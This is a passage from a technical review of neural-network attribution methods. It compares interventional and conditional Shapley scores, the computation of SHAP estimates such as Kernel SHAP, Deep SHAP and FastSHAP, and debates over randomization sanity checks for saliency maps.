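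This happened because combining two ordinary points often creates an outlier, since some features then follow 0 and others 1. The interventional calculation was therefore trying to explain what made a point unusual by comparing it with other unusual points. This is good evidence against using interventional scores to explain outlier detectors, but weaker evidence about other models, whose outputs may not depend so directly on whether the features agree.

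Other methods use different kinds of unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that with a black reference, Shapley values require images with black pixels scattered through them, while integrated gradients uses darker versions of the whole image. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule runs the network only on the input and the reference, never on a mixture of the two. A real example or a shuffled DNA sequence is a more realistic reference than background letter frequencies, since no real sequence has a position that is 30% A.

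### What conditional scores measure

Conditional scores avoid these mixtures, but they depend heavily on relationships in the data. Frye and colleagues show this with a model that predicts the true probability of every outcome. Its conditional value for a coalition is the probability of the outcome given the coalition's features, so the scores depend only on the data. They regard this as an advantage because the scores show which features are informative. But two models that both predict the true probabilities also get the same scores, even if one uses x1 and the other uses its copy.

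They tested this idea on a drug-use survey, using a model that predicted whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These results agreed with the original model's conditional scores, averaged over the data. The experiment supports interpreting conditional scores as measures of predictive information, but not as descriptions of how a particular model works.

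Interventional scores also depend on the data. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model x1 + x2, where the two features are independent and each is 1 or 2. Suppose x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 is 2 in 10%. At (2, 2) the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, even though the model gives the features equal weight. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. These scores depend only on how common each value is, whereas conditional scores also depend on how the features are related.

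The two sides draw opposite conclusions about fairness. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its average interventional score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. Frye and colleagues see the zero as a failure of the interventional score, because a network that behaves almost the same way is likely to have almost the same bias. Sundararajan and Najmi worry instead that an auditor could see a conditional score for a feature the developers deliberately left out and conclude that the model uses it.

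An auditor who wants to know whether the network uses the entry for sex should use interventional scores. Conditional scores are more useful for checking whether its predictions carry information about sex. But a conditional score above zero does not prove unfair treatment, because sex may be correlated with a relevant feature such as hours worked.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. If none of the input's values appears elsewhere in the training data, every coalition except the empty one matches only the input itself. Whichever feature comes first then receives all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Accepting approximate matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. Frye and colleagues instead train a second model,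 either to generate the missing features or to predict the value function directly. Errors in the second model then affect the explanation of the original model.

### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on the application. Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional scores. This was almost certain, because in a linear model like theirs a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to its average. The example still shows that someone who wants to change a model's decision needs interventional scores.

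Their second example used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because the conditional scores also credited correlated genes that the model had left out. Crediting features that the model doesn't use can therefore help a biologist choose which genes to test next.

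Chen and colleagues also got this advantage by training a different linear model, one that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Its interventional scores recovered more of the 40 than the first model's had. A researcher who wants related genes to share the credit can therefore change the model and keep the interventional value function.

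## Computing SHAP values for a neural network

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, which takes 262,144 runs of the network for 18 features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit at 20 to 25 features, but a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The interventional value function increases the number of runs further, because each coalition needs one run per reference.

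Some methods avoid this by running the network on only a sample of coalitions. They work for any model, but their scores vary from one calculation to the next. Others use the network's layers or gradients, which is much faster but can leave an error that more computation does not remove. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms by these two kinds of error, variance and bias.

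The prize-money question from the SHAP user study shows both. The output is the maximum of three scores (5, 4 and 0). With a reference of all zeros, their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, the program starts from the reference, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. With n features, each order takes n + 1 runs of the network, and the credits add up exactly to the total change in output from the reference.

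For the maximum, every order in which the 5 arrives before the 4 gives (5, 0, 0), and every other order gives (1, 4, 0). The average over randomly sampled orders approaches the SHAP values, (3, 2, 0). The typical error in the first score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so it is 2 after one order, 0.2 after 100 and 0.02 after 10,000.

Running each order in reverse as well reduces the error. In this example, one of the two always gives (5, 0, 0) and the other (1, 4, 0), so their average is exactly right. The average is exact only when no more than two features interact at a time, but Chen, Covert and colleagues report that pairing does about as well in practice as several more complicated schemes. The program can also sample orders separately for each feature. This takes about twice as many runs, but the program can then use most of them on the features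 whose contributions vary most.

Sampling can still take a long time. For a network that reads 200 letters of DNA, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross ran about 800,000 iterations per sequence before the scores settled. For 50 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, they report that sampling took 6 million evaluations and about four hours.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, treats the scores as the coefficients of a regression. It runs the network on a set of coalitions and finds the scores φᵢ that minimise

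Σ_S w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ]²,

on condition that all the scores together add up to the full change in output. The weight w(S), called the Shapley kernel, depends only on the size of the coalition:

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that a single feature's effect is most visible in very small and very large coalitions.

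With three features, every coalition except the empty and full ones has the same weight, so the regression for the maximum is easy to check.

| Present | Maximum | Prediction from (3, 2, 0) | Prediction from (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

No additive scores fit all six rows. Among scores that sum to 5, (3, 2, 0) has the lowest total squared error, 16, compared with 32 for (5, 0, 0).

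To see why the best fit is the Shapley value, consider moving a little credit from feature j to feature i. The prediction changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. At the best fit, a tiny move must leave the total error unchanged, which gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = the weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}),

taken over all coalitions T that contain neither feature, with weights w(T ∪ {i}). Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same kind of average, with weights proportional to |T|! (n − |T| − 2)!. The Shapley kernel is the choice of w that makes the two sets of weights agree. The regression scores and the Shapley values then have the same differences and the same sum, so they are equal. In the example, replacing the 4 with the 5 raises the output by 1 whether or not the 0 is present, so the first two scores must differ by 1.

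The proof applies only when Kernel SHAP evaluates every coalition, which saves no computation over the original formula. In practice Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, so its scores vary from run to run, although they always have the right sum. Some versions add a penalty that shrinks the scores, which reduces this variance but introduces bias.

Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than sampled orders for the same accuracy, but they tested only two decision trees. On a digit classifier, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross found it less accurate than sampled orders, even without the penalty. Chen, Covert and colleagues used tree models, for which software can compute exact Shapley values quickly. With 10 or 79 features, Kernel SHAP did best when each coalition was paired with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, and this beat the other methods. With 280 features,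 sampling each feature separately and using more runs on those whose estimates varied most worked better. They suspected this was because many of the 280 features hardly mattered. When they added 100 useless features to the 10-feature data, the methods that concentrate their runs in this way were affected least.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP passes multipliers back through the network layer by layer, as DeepLIFT does, instead of sampling coalitions. Lundberg and Lee define each multiplier as the Shapley value of an input to one component, divided by the change in that input. For weighted sums and ReLUs, these multipliers equal those given by DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. Deep SHAP therefore differs from DeepLIFT with Rescale only at components that combine several inputs nonlinearly, such as max-pooling. Lundberg and Lee describe max-pooling as an open problem for the original DeepLIFT.

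The derivative of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others. For the maximum of 5, 4 and 0, multiplying each input by its derivative therefore gives (5, 0, 0), and nothing that feeds the 4 receives any credit. Deep SHAP instead uses the Shapley values, which are easy to find after sorting the inputs. Either of the two largest inputs is enough to reach 4, so they share that amount equally. Only the largest reaches 5, so it also receives the remaining 1, and the result is (3, 2, 0). For n inputs, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm takes on the order of n² steps instead of n · 2ⁿ.

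The multipliers are then 3/5 = 0.6 for the first input and 2/4 = 0.5 for the second. The third input is unchanged and gets no credit. Suppose the second input, 4, is twice a pixel whose value is 2. The pixel's multiplier is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it contributes 1 × 2 = 2, whereas the gradient would give it 0.

The 2017 version of Deep SHAP compared the input with a single reference, the average of the data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) instead computes scores against each of several references and averages them, to match the interventional value function. For the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) from the previous section, the average reference gave each feature a score of 1 instead of the correct 0.5. When the two examples in the data are used as separate references, each feature scores 1 against one and 0 against the other, which average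 to 0.5. This method requires a forward and a backward pass for each reference.

The user can also choose the references to fit the question. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a network's prediction of an older man's risk of death. With references from the general population, his age and sex had large scores. With other older men as references, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more.

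### Correct sums and wrong splits

A network can also compute the maximum of a and b as b + ReLU(a − b). At (5, 4), with a reference of zeros, the ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, so its multiplier is 1. The input a receives 5, while b receives 4 directly and −4 through the ReLU, totaling 0. Deep SHAP therefore gives (5, 0) instead of the exact Shapley values, (3, 2). The Rescale rule makes the same kind of error for the minimum.

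Each step in this calculation uses the correct Shapley values for its own component, but combining them introduces an error because, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross point out, the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. The Shapley value of b depends partly on the output when b is present without a. In that case the ReLU receives −4 and stays off, and the output is 4. Deep SHAP runs the network only on the full input and the reference, so it never computes this output.

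The scores still add up to 5 because each component passes to its inputs exactly as much credit as it receives from above. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove this by induction over the layers. The proof assumes only that the scores at each component have the right sum, so it would also apply to a rule that gave the 4 all the credit. Checking the sum can reveal that a program mishandles a layer, but it cannot distinguish (5, 0) from (3, 2). Averaging over many references does not guarantee a better split, since the scores for each reference can contain the same kind of error.

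DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives the correct (3, 2) in this example because each of its two groups contains a single input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out that a rule could use more than two groups, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) instead restricts the network itself. Each hidden unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, so calculating its Shapley values exactly takes little computation. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues, the scores are exact for a network with one hidden layer, but such networks predict less accurately. With several layers, the scores are only approximate.

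### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, the method behind GradientExplainer in the shap software package, averages integrated gradients over many references. For each sample, the program draws a reference x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1, then computes one gradient at that point on the line from x′ to x. The score is the average

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

With a limited number of samples, the scores only approximately add up to the difference between the output and its average over the references.

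Expected gradients can be a poor approximation of Shapley values, although Koenen and Wright describe its results as approximate Shapley values. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (5, 4, 0), the first score is always the largest, so the gradient is always (1, 0, 0). With a reference of zeros, expected gradients therefore gives (5, 0, 0), however many samples are used. Integrated gradients computes the Aumann–Shapley value, which suits games with infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross doubt how well this describes a network with a limited number of features, some of which have large effects. Expected gradients has an advantage over Deep SHAP because its result depends only on the function, so rewriting the maximum with a ReLU does not change it.

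### Learned estimators

A second neural network can learn to produce the scores. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains one with the same objective as Kernel SHAP. At each training step, the program draws an input, a class and a coalition, and the second network outputs a score for every feature. The training error is the squared difference between the sum of the scores in the coalition and the change in the first network's output. Training doesn't require true Shapley values, because the network that minimises this error, under the condition on the sum, returns exact Shapley values.

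A real network does not reach that minimum, so its scores have errors that vary between training runs. If the scores don't add up to the correct total, the program can spread the difference equally over the features, which always brings the scores closer to the true values overall. The corrected scores always have the right sum, so the sum can't be used to measure the remaining error.

On three data sets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's estimates with those from Kernel SHAP run until it converged. Ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match a single pass of FastSHAP, and sampling feature orders together with their reverses needed 200 to 500. By default, FastSHAP approximates the conditional value function, using a third network trained to predict from incomplete inputs. Deep SHAP estimates a different quantity, so the two methods'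 scores can differ even when both are accurate.

### Measured errors and running times

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross measured how far the fast methods are from the true Shapley values and introduced their own method, DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation). For each feature and each coalition size, DASP estimates the mean and variance of the signals from random coalitions of that size. It passes these through the layers with and without the feature, and the difference in the average output is the feature's contribution. This takes up to about n² evaluations for n features. Its errors come from treating the signals in each layer as independent and normally distributed.

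The DASP paper reports exact Shapley values for 100 predictions of a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. For DNA sequences and handwritten digits, it uses estimates from sampling feature orders until the values converged. DASP was closer to the Shapley values than integrated gradients or DeepLIFT in all three tests, and sampling needed many more runs to become more accurate than DASP. On DNA, the best backward-pass method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that had also done best in the original DeepLIFT experiments. The paper omits Deep SHAP on the grounds that it is equivalent to Rescale when the reference is all zeros, so the Rescale results are also evidence of Deep SHAP's error.

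Jethani and colleagues timed several methods on two sets of photographs, using one graphics processor. The table gives the minutes each method took to explain 1,000 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 453.69 | 1,089.50 |
| Deep SHAP | 5.39 | 6.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| FastSHAP, once trained | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Training for FastSHAP | 693.57 | 146.49 |

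Kernel SHAP was slow even though it scored only 196 regions per image instead of every pixel. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP, including training, after explaining about 1,500 images, but it needs about 130,000 images to overtake Deep SHAP.

Jethani and colleagues could not compute true Shapley values for these images, so they used removal tests instead. Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP had similar results, but two methods can do equally well in such a test while assigning different scores to the inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also used removal tests, and found Deep SHAP competitive with sampling and at least ten times faster. They recommend it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with stronger guarantees until it converges, or using a model that people can interpret directly.

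### Fewer features and better samples

For large models, researchers often reduce n by treating groups of inputs as single features. *MeClear* (2026) treats each stored memory of a language-model agent as one feature and samples orderings of the memories. Grouping reduces the computation, but the scores no longer show which part of a group mattered.

Other recent methods are designed to get more information from each model run. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the value of each coalition and that of its complement, because adding the same amount to both leaves every Shapley value unchanged. OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), runs the model on coalitions paired with their complements and fits a polynomial only to these differences.

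Most estimators decide how to sample before they see any outputs. ShaplEIG instead fits a statistical model to the outputs so far and picks the next coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, but its calculations can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with the idea behind OddSHAP and cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. In the paper's tests, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than the best non-adaptive estimators in the same total time, provided that one run of the model took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. At a tenth of a second per run, 3,000 runs take five minutes for a single prediction.

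## Randomization tests and what they prove

Researchers can measure the error of a SHAP estimate because they know which number it estimates, but they have no correct answer to compare an attribution with when they judge its faithfulness. Randomization tests don't need one, because they only check whether the attribution changes when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues applied these tests to saliency maps in 2018 and found that guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for a trained network as for one with random weights. Later researchers have disputed what that result proves.

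### Three ways to damage a network

The tests compare two attributions of the same image, one from a trained network and one from a damaged version of it. Adebayo and colleagues damaged their networks in three ways:

- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. In Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps. Each step randomized one more block of layers, until no trained weights were left.
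- They randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on.
- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The labels then had nothing to do with the images, so the network could only memorize them. Training continued until it got more than 95% of the training images right, although it did no better than guessing on new ones.

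Besides Inception v3, the tests covered small networks trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. It made no difference whether the random weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which check whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a signed rank correlation of −1 but an absolute rank correlation of 1. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth recorded the edge directions in each part of each map and correlated the two records. When a gradient map was compared with pure noise, all four measures were within 0.002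 of zero.

### What changed and what did not

The gradient map changed as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, and Grad-CAM's heatmap changed too. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were randomized. Randomizing single layers gave the same pattern. The researchers also tested a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided maps before and after they randomized every weight were virtually indistinguishable.

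Whether Grad-CAM passed depended on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as the maps from guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In the example of a bird, its outline was still visible after several blocks had been lost, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the edge measure all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, integrated gradients gives feature i the score

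(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ,

so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. (The formula in the 2018 paper has an extra factor of one half, which is a slip. For f = 2x at x = 3, with a reference of 0, it would give a score of 3 although the output has risen by 6.) Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied an image by two unrelated random vectors, and the image's structure dominated both products.

The networks trained on shuffled labels gave less clear results. The gradient changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps became more disconnected. Guided maps changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, because an analyst could take such a map for a sensible explanation. But a network that has memorized the label of every training digit still has to recognize the digit by its strokes, so a faithful map might well highlight them.

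### Edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output, as measured by SSIM. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges, the guided maps looked much the same as before.

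The comparison shows that judging maps by eye can be misleading. Edges often lie on the object the network has to recognise, so a picture of edges can look like a map of what the network relied on.

A convolutional layer can produce such a picture without training. For example, suppose a row of pixels has a brightness of 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The network slides a filter with weights (−2, 1, 0.5) along the row, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In the flat areas the filter's response is negative, so the ReLUs output 0 and the gradient is 0. The response is positive only at the two positions where the filter spans the step, and the four pixels around the step get gradients of −2, −1, 1.5 and 0.5.

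Reversing the sign of every weight makes the filter respond everywhere except at the step. The gradient is then 0.5 throughout the flat areas and −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1 at the same four pixels. Both gradient maps mark the step, even though the networks have opposite weights. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an untrained network with one 3 × 3 filter, where the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all acted like edge detectors.

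### From an unchanged map to an unfaithful method

Written out in steps, the inference against guided backpropagation is:

1. A faithful map depends on the network's weights.
2. Randomizing the weights changes the network.
3. The guided map did not change.
4. Therefore the guided map is not faithful.

Every step holds for the two-unit network used earlier to explain guided backpropagation. Changing one weight in that network reversed the sign of the output but left the guided map the same.

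Each step in the reasoning behind these tests is less certain for large networks, and the main objections each concern one of these steps. A faithful map has to depend on the function the network computes, but networks with different weights can compute the same function. Randomizing the weights in some layers may also leave much of the network's behaviour unchanged. Whether a map "did not change" also depends on how one compares the two maps.

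### Signs and black pixels

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients against an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They objected that the paper compared maps using only absolute values.

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black reference these pixels get an attribution of zero from every network, trained or random. Sundararajan and Taly point out that these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between the absolute values of two networks' attributions. Two otherwise unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 even if only half of their entries are replaced with zeros in the same places.

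Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits and compared the scores in three ways.

| Comparison | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. If the input is (10, 1), a trained network with gradient (1, −2) gives scores of (10, −2), and a random network with gradient (−2, 1) gives (−20, 1). Both signs flip and the gradients rank the inputs in opposite orders, but the first input has the larger absolute score both times. Sundararajan and Taly found that multiplying digits by random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424, close to what they had measured.

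This is a good defence of integrated gradients against the charge that it ignores the weights. The later *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both kinds of correlation and also finds that the signs change. But many programs display absolute values, and someone who sees only those can still mistake a random network's map for a trained one's. Sundararajan and Taly accept that such displays need more work, and say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

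Changing the method can also make the difference between the trained and randomized networks visible. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete for each pixel by using the gradients of all the logits, not just the chosen class's. With this change, gradient times input and LRP both pass the randomization tests.

None of these defenses applies to guided backpropagation. Its maps are not multiplied by the input, and they stayed the same in the 2018 tests on every network and data set.

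### Images with more than one object

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the test images can make the maps for a trained and a random network alike, even if the method is faithful to both networks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one object near the centre. A trained network should rely on that object, and a random network may also respond to it most strongly because there is little else to respond to.

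They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the testers use. To isolate the effect of training on the map, they average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x),

where S is the map for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network.

Their first experiment has two equally likely tasks. In one, the network has to recognise the digit. In the other, half of the images are missing the bottom of the digit, and the network has to say whether the digit is whole. A whole digit therefore has a ⅔ probability of coming from the first task and a ⅓ probability of coming from the second. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the trained and the random map is about zero in the first task but clearly not zero in the second, so the average is not zero either.

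They also used images that contain two things:

- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to identify the addition, both with an accuracy of 99%. The guided maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
- They put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its guided map was positive only on the espresso, which determined the label, while the maps from a random network and from one without this extra training covered both photographs.

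The plain gradient did equally well in these experiments, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer it.

The evidence is a set of example pictures without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided maps never depend on what a network has learned. The result also fits the finding that guided maps depend mainly on the convolutional filters, since training on paired photographs can change the filters so that they respond less to the irrelevant photograph in each pair.

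The average over tasks is less convincing as a replacement for the original test. Someone debugging a digit recogniser needs to know whether the map would reveal a fault in that recogniser, which a large difference on another task doesn't show. Yona and Greenfeld are right, though, that an unchanged map could be the correct map for both networks.

### What random weights leave in place

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question whether randomizing a network from the top changes it enough. They give three reasons why a faithful map should stay partly the same.

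Pixels that don't affect the output of the lower layers cannot affect anything above them. Suppose the trained part of a network computes h = ReLU(x1), which doesn't depend on x2, and the randomized part multiplies h by a weight w. At the input (1, 1), gradient times input gives (2, 0) when w is 2 and (−3, 0) when w is −3. The score for x2 must be 0 in both cases, and the absolute values of the two maps are identical after scaling. Binder and colleagues found that a lake and some grass in one photograph stayed irrelevant after they randomized every layer of VGG-16 above the twelfth.

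Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The output is then approximately the sum of a part that depends on the randomized weights and a part that doesn't. For example, if y = x1 + θ·x2 and the input is (10, 1), changing θ from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the scores from (10, 0.5) to (10, −0.5) and the output from 10.5 to 9.5. A faithful map should hardly change here, because the network has hardly changed. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of the 34-layer ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

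The last reason, which applies to any ReLU network, is that strongly active units tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random. Suppose two groups of units, equal in number, feed into a layer with random weights, and every activation in one group is ten times as large as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, then by their theorem the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions of the image that strongly activate the trained lower layers are therefore likely to keep high scores.

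These arguments give strong reason not to read much into a map that survives randomizing a few top layers. They are weaker when all the weights are random, because no trained lower layers are left to preserve anything. All the weights were random in the X-ray network, and in Inception v3 after the seventeenth step.

### Noise scores best

Binder and colleagues also prove that the similarity measures reward noise. The part of SSIM that compares the structure of two patches, A and B, is

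(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the two patches are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, the best possible result. A method that returned random numbers would therefore do extremely well.

Methods whose maps are only partly noise also benefit. Suppose a map consists of a signal with variance 1 that randomization does not affect, plus noise with variance 4 that is drawn anew for each map. With C close to zero, the formula gives 2/(5 + 5) = 0.2. The method looks highly sensitive to the weights, although the meaningful part of its map is the same before and after randomization. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so this effect may partly explain the gradient's good result in 2018.

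Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because another kind of test ranked the methods differently. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

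That result is evidence that guided maps pick out regions that matter to the prediction, but not that they explain the choice of class. Blurring mainly destroys edges and texture, so an edge map may be a good guide to which patches to blur, whatever the network has learned.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only give a yes or no answer, and that nobody should use the size of the change in the explanation to rank methods that pass. They do not reject the idea that changing the weights should change the explanation.

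### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these faults. Their first change was to randomize from the input layer up, so that no trained features remained below the random ones. In either order, randomizing a single layer reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, to chance. But the maps changed much faster when randomization started at the input layer. Those from guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed too, and the differences between methods shrank.

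The smoothed version of the test reduces noise in the maps by adding random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the 50 resulting maps before comparing the trained and damaged networks. The gradient methods did worse on this version because averaging removed noise that had made their maps for the two networks look different. Guided backpropagation's results hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. On these figures, noise explains only about a tenth of the gap between methods.

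Their other test avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores are nearly equal and high when they are spread over many bins. The result of the test is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network,

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained.

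Hedström and colleagues reason that randomizing a network's weights removes what it has learned, so a faithful method's explanations should become less informative and their entropy should rise. By this measure, guided backpropagation scored better than the gradient and its smoothed version, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and data set.

The entropy test ignores where the scores are. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have the same entropy, so a method whose map moved to the opposite corner of the image would show no change. Random scores usually ranked low, but LRP, Grad-CAM and smoothed gradients sometimes ranked even lower.

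Hedström and colleagues then scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1. A test scores high if small disturbances of the image or the network don't change its results and large ones do. Over 16 combinations of network, data and attribution methods, the original test averages 0.61, the smoothed one 0.62 and the entropy test 0.65. These are small improvements, and a test can be reliable in this sense without identifying faithful methods.

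The output of every method they tried changed to some extent, including guided backpropagation and GradientSHAP, a version of expected gradients. They conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. That standard is generous to guided backpropagation, since on ordinary photographs the change may be too small for a user to see.

### DeepLIFT, SHAP and transformers

The best recent figures for DeepLIFT and SHAP come from *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares maps before and after randomization on 565 photographs, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. In each cell of the table, the first number is the rank correlation of absolute values and the second is the correlation of edge directions.

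| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.35 | not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

DeepLIFT kept about as much structure as integrated gradients. This is probably the effect Sundararajan and Taly described, since DeepLIFT also multiplies by the difference from a reference and the comparison ignores signs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input puts the input's patterns into the map regardless of the weights. They add that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

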